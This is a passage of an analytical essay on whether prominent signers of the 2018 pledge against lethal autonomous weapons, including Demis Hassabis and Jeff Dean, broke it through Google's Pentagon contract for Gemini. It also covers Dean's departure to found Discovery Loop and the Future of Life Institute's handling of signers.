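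He has good evidence for what the military wants. The Pentagon requested $54.6 billion in its fiscal year 2027 budget for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which helps run the drone swarm contest, according to The Next Web. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) says the Pentagon's January AI memo apparently removed a requirement that operators of autonomous weapons be able to exercise appropriate human judgment over the use of force.

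The natural defence is that failing to forbid a use is different from supporting it. Turner anticipates this and answers that "a blindfold does not absolve responsibility". Google has at least discouraged the use in question. Its spokesperson told Axios, for *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026), that the company remains committed to the view that nobody should use AI for autonomous weaponry "without appropriate human oversight".

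Suppose a chemist who has promised never to support chemical weapons sells an ordinary reactor to an army that has just set aside billions for nerve gas. Under the contract, the army "should not" use the reactor for nerve gas, but she has no way to stop it, and she agrees to remove any safety lock the army dislikes. If the reactor ends up making nerve gas, hardly anyone would accept the excuse that she had merely failed to forbid it. If the army uses it to make fertiliser, she has been reckless with her promise but has not supported a weapon.

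Nobody has shown which of these happened with Gemini. The model is reportedly still too large and slow to fly a drone, so engineers would more probably use it to write or test a weapon's software, on networks that Google cannot inspect. Hassabis and DeepMind knew, or could easily have found out, what the customer wanted and what the contract allowed. Turner has therefore made a good case that they accepted a serious risk of breaking the pledge. He has not shown that they broke it, and the secrecy may mean he never can.

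His argument also needs a limit, because otherwise signers who supply the Pentagon with chips or office software would have broken the pledge too. Turner's version is limited to people who know about the contract and either have some power over the product or could easily find another job. On this reading, Hassabis and Dean bore far more responsibility than a junior DeepMind engineer who had signed the pledge as a student and was now improving Gemini's grammar.

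An engineer who changed Gemini's safety filters so that it would help select human targets for an autonomous weapon would be in a different position from all of them, because adapting the model to the weapon counts as support on almost any reading of the pledge. There is no public evidence that anyone at Google has done this.

### Hassabis's case for staying

Hassabis gave his biographer a more general argument for staying at Google, in passages that Turner quotes. After Google bought DeepMind, he tried to get it a semi-independent board, but Pichai refused. Hassabis came to think that governance boards would probably fail in a crisis anyway. He also thought it unrealistic to set "bright-line principles years in advance", because people would probably draw the lines in the wrong places. He thought it was better to earn Google's trust, so that "when a safety issue comes up, you can help to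 decide it".

Turner asks what this influence achieved. Hassabis led DeepMind throughout the negotiations, and the contract still contains no binding limit on autonomous weapons. Turner adds that a person with a say in decisions faces the same pressure as a board, but with less transparency and with company shares, friendships and a career at stake. He accepts that Hassabis may have prevented something worse.

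Google's withdrawal from the drone swarm contest is the best evidence that people inside the company can still stop a weapons project. But reports do not identify who took part in the ethics review, so it is not clear that Hassabis deserves any credit. The project's purpose was also obvious from the start, whereas under an "any lawful use" contract the Pentagon does not have to tell Google about a new project, so an influential insider may have nothing to object to.

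Influence can also be a reason to break a promise, but the promise is still broken. Hassabis may have been right to stay if he helped prevent worse contracts, but he would still have supported the weapons if his model went into them. His warning about drawing lines too early applies fairly well to the 2018 pledge. Someone who believes it has a good reason not to sign such pledges, or to say openly that he signed one too soon.

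### Explain, renounce or quit

Turner thinks a signer in this position has three honest options. She can publicly explain how her job is consistent with the pledge, say plainly that she no longer holds to it and why, or resign. He thinks she should not keep the credit for signing while saying nothing.

An explanation could be short. Hassabis could say, for example, that he takes "support" to mean working directly on a weapon, or that he has assurances that nobody will build Gemini into a weapon. Others could then decide whether to believe him. But some assurances may be classified, and a signer who relied on those could say only that they existed.

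Renouncing the pledge would be a smaller sacrifice than resigning, and a signer could have respectable reasons for it. She may have decided that Russia or China will deploy these weapons regardless, or that Ronald Arkin was right that machines could spare civilians. She would still be bound by a promise that others had relied on, but telling them she had changed her mind would at least let them stop relying on it.

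The pledge does not require any of this. Its signers promised to refrain from certain acts, and a signer who has refrained does not owe anyone an explanation. Turner's better argument is about trust. He writes that if signers stay silent while their company sells its models to a military that wants autonomous weapons, customers and governments will learn that such people do not act even when their clearest commitment is at stake, and will trust their next promise less. This seems to make an explanation good practice for famous signers, whose names persuaded others to sign, but it asks too much of a little-known engineer, who would mostly be drawing her manager's attention to herself.

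His list also omits the option of staying at the company but refusing particular work, which many signers would prefer. A researcher could move to a project on protein structures, or decline to adjust Gemini for military customers. Turner would probably consider this consistent with the pledge, provided the researcher said so. This option is much less convincing for the person in charge of Gemini, who cannot move the whole model away from the contract.

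### Jeff Dean's departure

On 5 August 2026, a few weeks after Turner's essay appeared, Dean left Google after 27 years. He and three senior colleagues founded Discovery Loop, which aims to automate scientific research, starting with machine learning. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance profit with a stated public purpose. The same day, Hassabis gave up running DeepMind and became its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reported that a Google spokesperson said the two moves were unconnected.

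Dean has not publicly linked his departure to the pledge or the Pentagon. He indicated to *The New York Times* that leaving a public company would give him more freedom to pursue scientific discovery, and said the start-up might make decisions that were not purely in its financial interest, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*. The founders told *Wired* that the idea had come together only weeks earlier. Turner welcomed the news and said Dean had honoured his pledge by leaving, but acknowledged that no public information tied the decision to the contract.

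Dean's behaviour has fitted the pledge better since August, because he no longer leads the development of a model that Google supplies to the Pentagon. His reasons for leaving do not matter here, since the pledge is a promise about conduct. This does not settle whether he was supporting autonomous weapons during the three months between the contract and his departure.

Dean's break with Google is also incomplete. The Next Web's *Google named the new boss of Gemini 4* reports that Alphabet invested in Discovery Loop, that Google will provide Discovery Loop's computing power for the first year, and that Google wants a joint research agreement on machine learning systems. Buying computing power from Google contributes only very remotely to anything the Pentagon does. Joint research could contribute more directly if it improved Gemini, though it would still be much further from a weapon than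 Dean's old job.

Alphabet's shares fell by about 5 per cent on the news. Investors were also reacting to Hassabis's move and the loss of the other founders, but the fall suggests that Turner was right about how much Dean's departure could hurt the company. If Dean had told Pichai in March that he would leave over the contract, Pichai would have had to take him seriously.

### What the organiser has done about signers

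The Future of Life Institute, which organised the pledge, published *Statement from Max Tegmark on the Department of War's ultimatum* (2026) on the day of the Pentagon's deadline for Anthropic. Tegmark commended Anthropic, OpenAI and "leading researchers from across AI companies" for defending human control over killing, and called on all AI companies to do the same. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon that day. Tegmark did not mention the pledge, or that one of its most famous signers was then competing to build drone swarms.

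There seems to be no public record of the Future of Life Institute challenging a signer over the pledge or removing one from the list. The Institute still invites new people to sign.

The Institute may have had an awkward relationship with Musk in particular. He sat on its board when it launched the pledge (Fortune, 2018), and Business Standard describes the Institute as "once funded by Elon Musk". It has not commented on his conduct, but nothing suggests that these ties are the reason. It has not publicly challenged DeepMind either, and Tegmark's statement shows that it was putting its effort into legislation. In April one of its staff was pressing Congress for more transparency about military AI, and in September it co-sponsored a forum in New York where ministers called for treaty negotiations.

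No signer seems to have formally withdrawn. The Institute could ask the best-known signers whether they still stand by the pledge and publish their answers beside their names. That would be more useful than deleting names, because the list is the easiest way for outsiders to see who made the promise.
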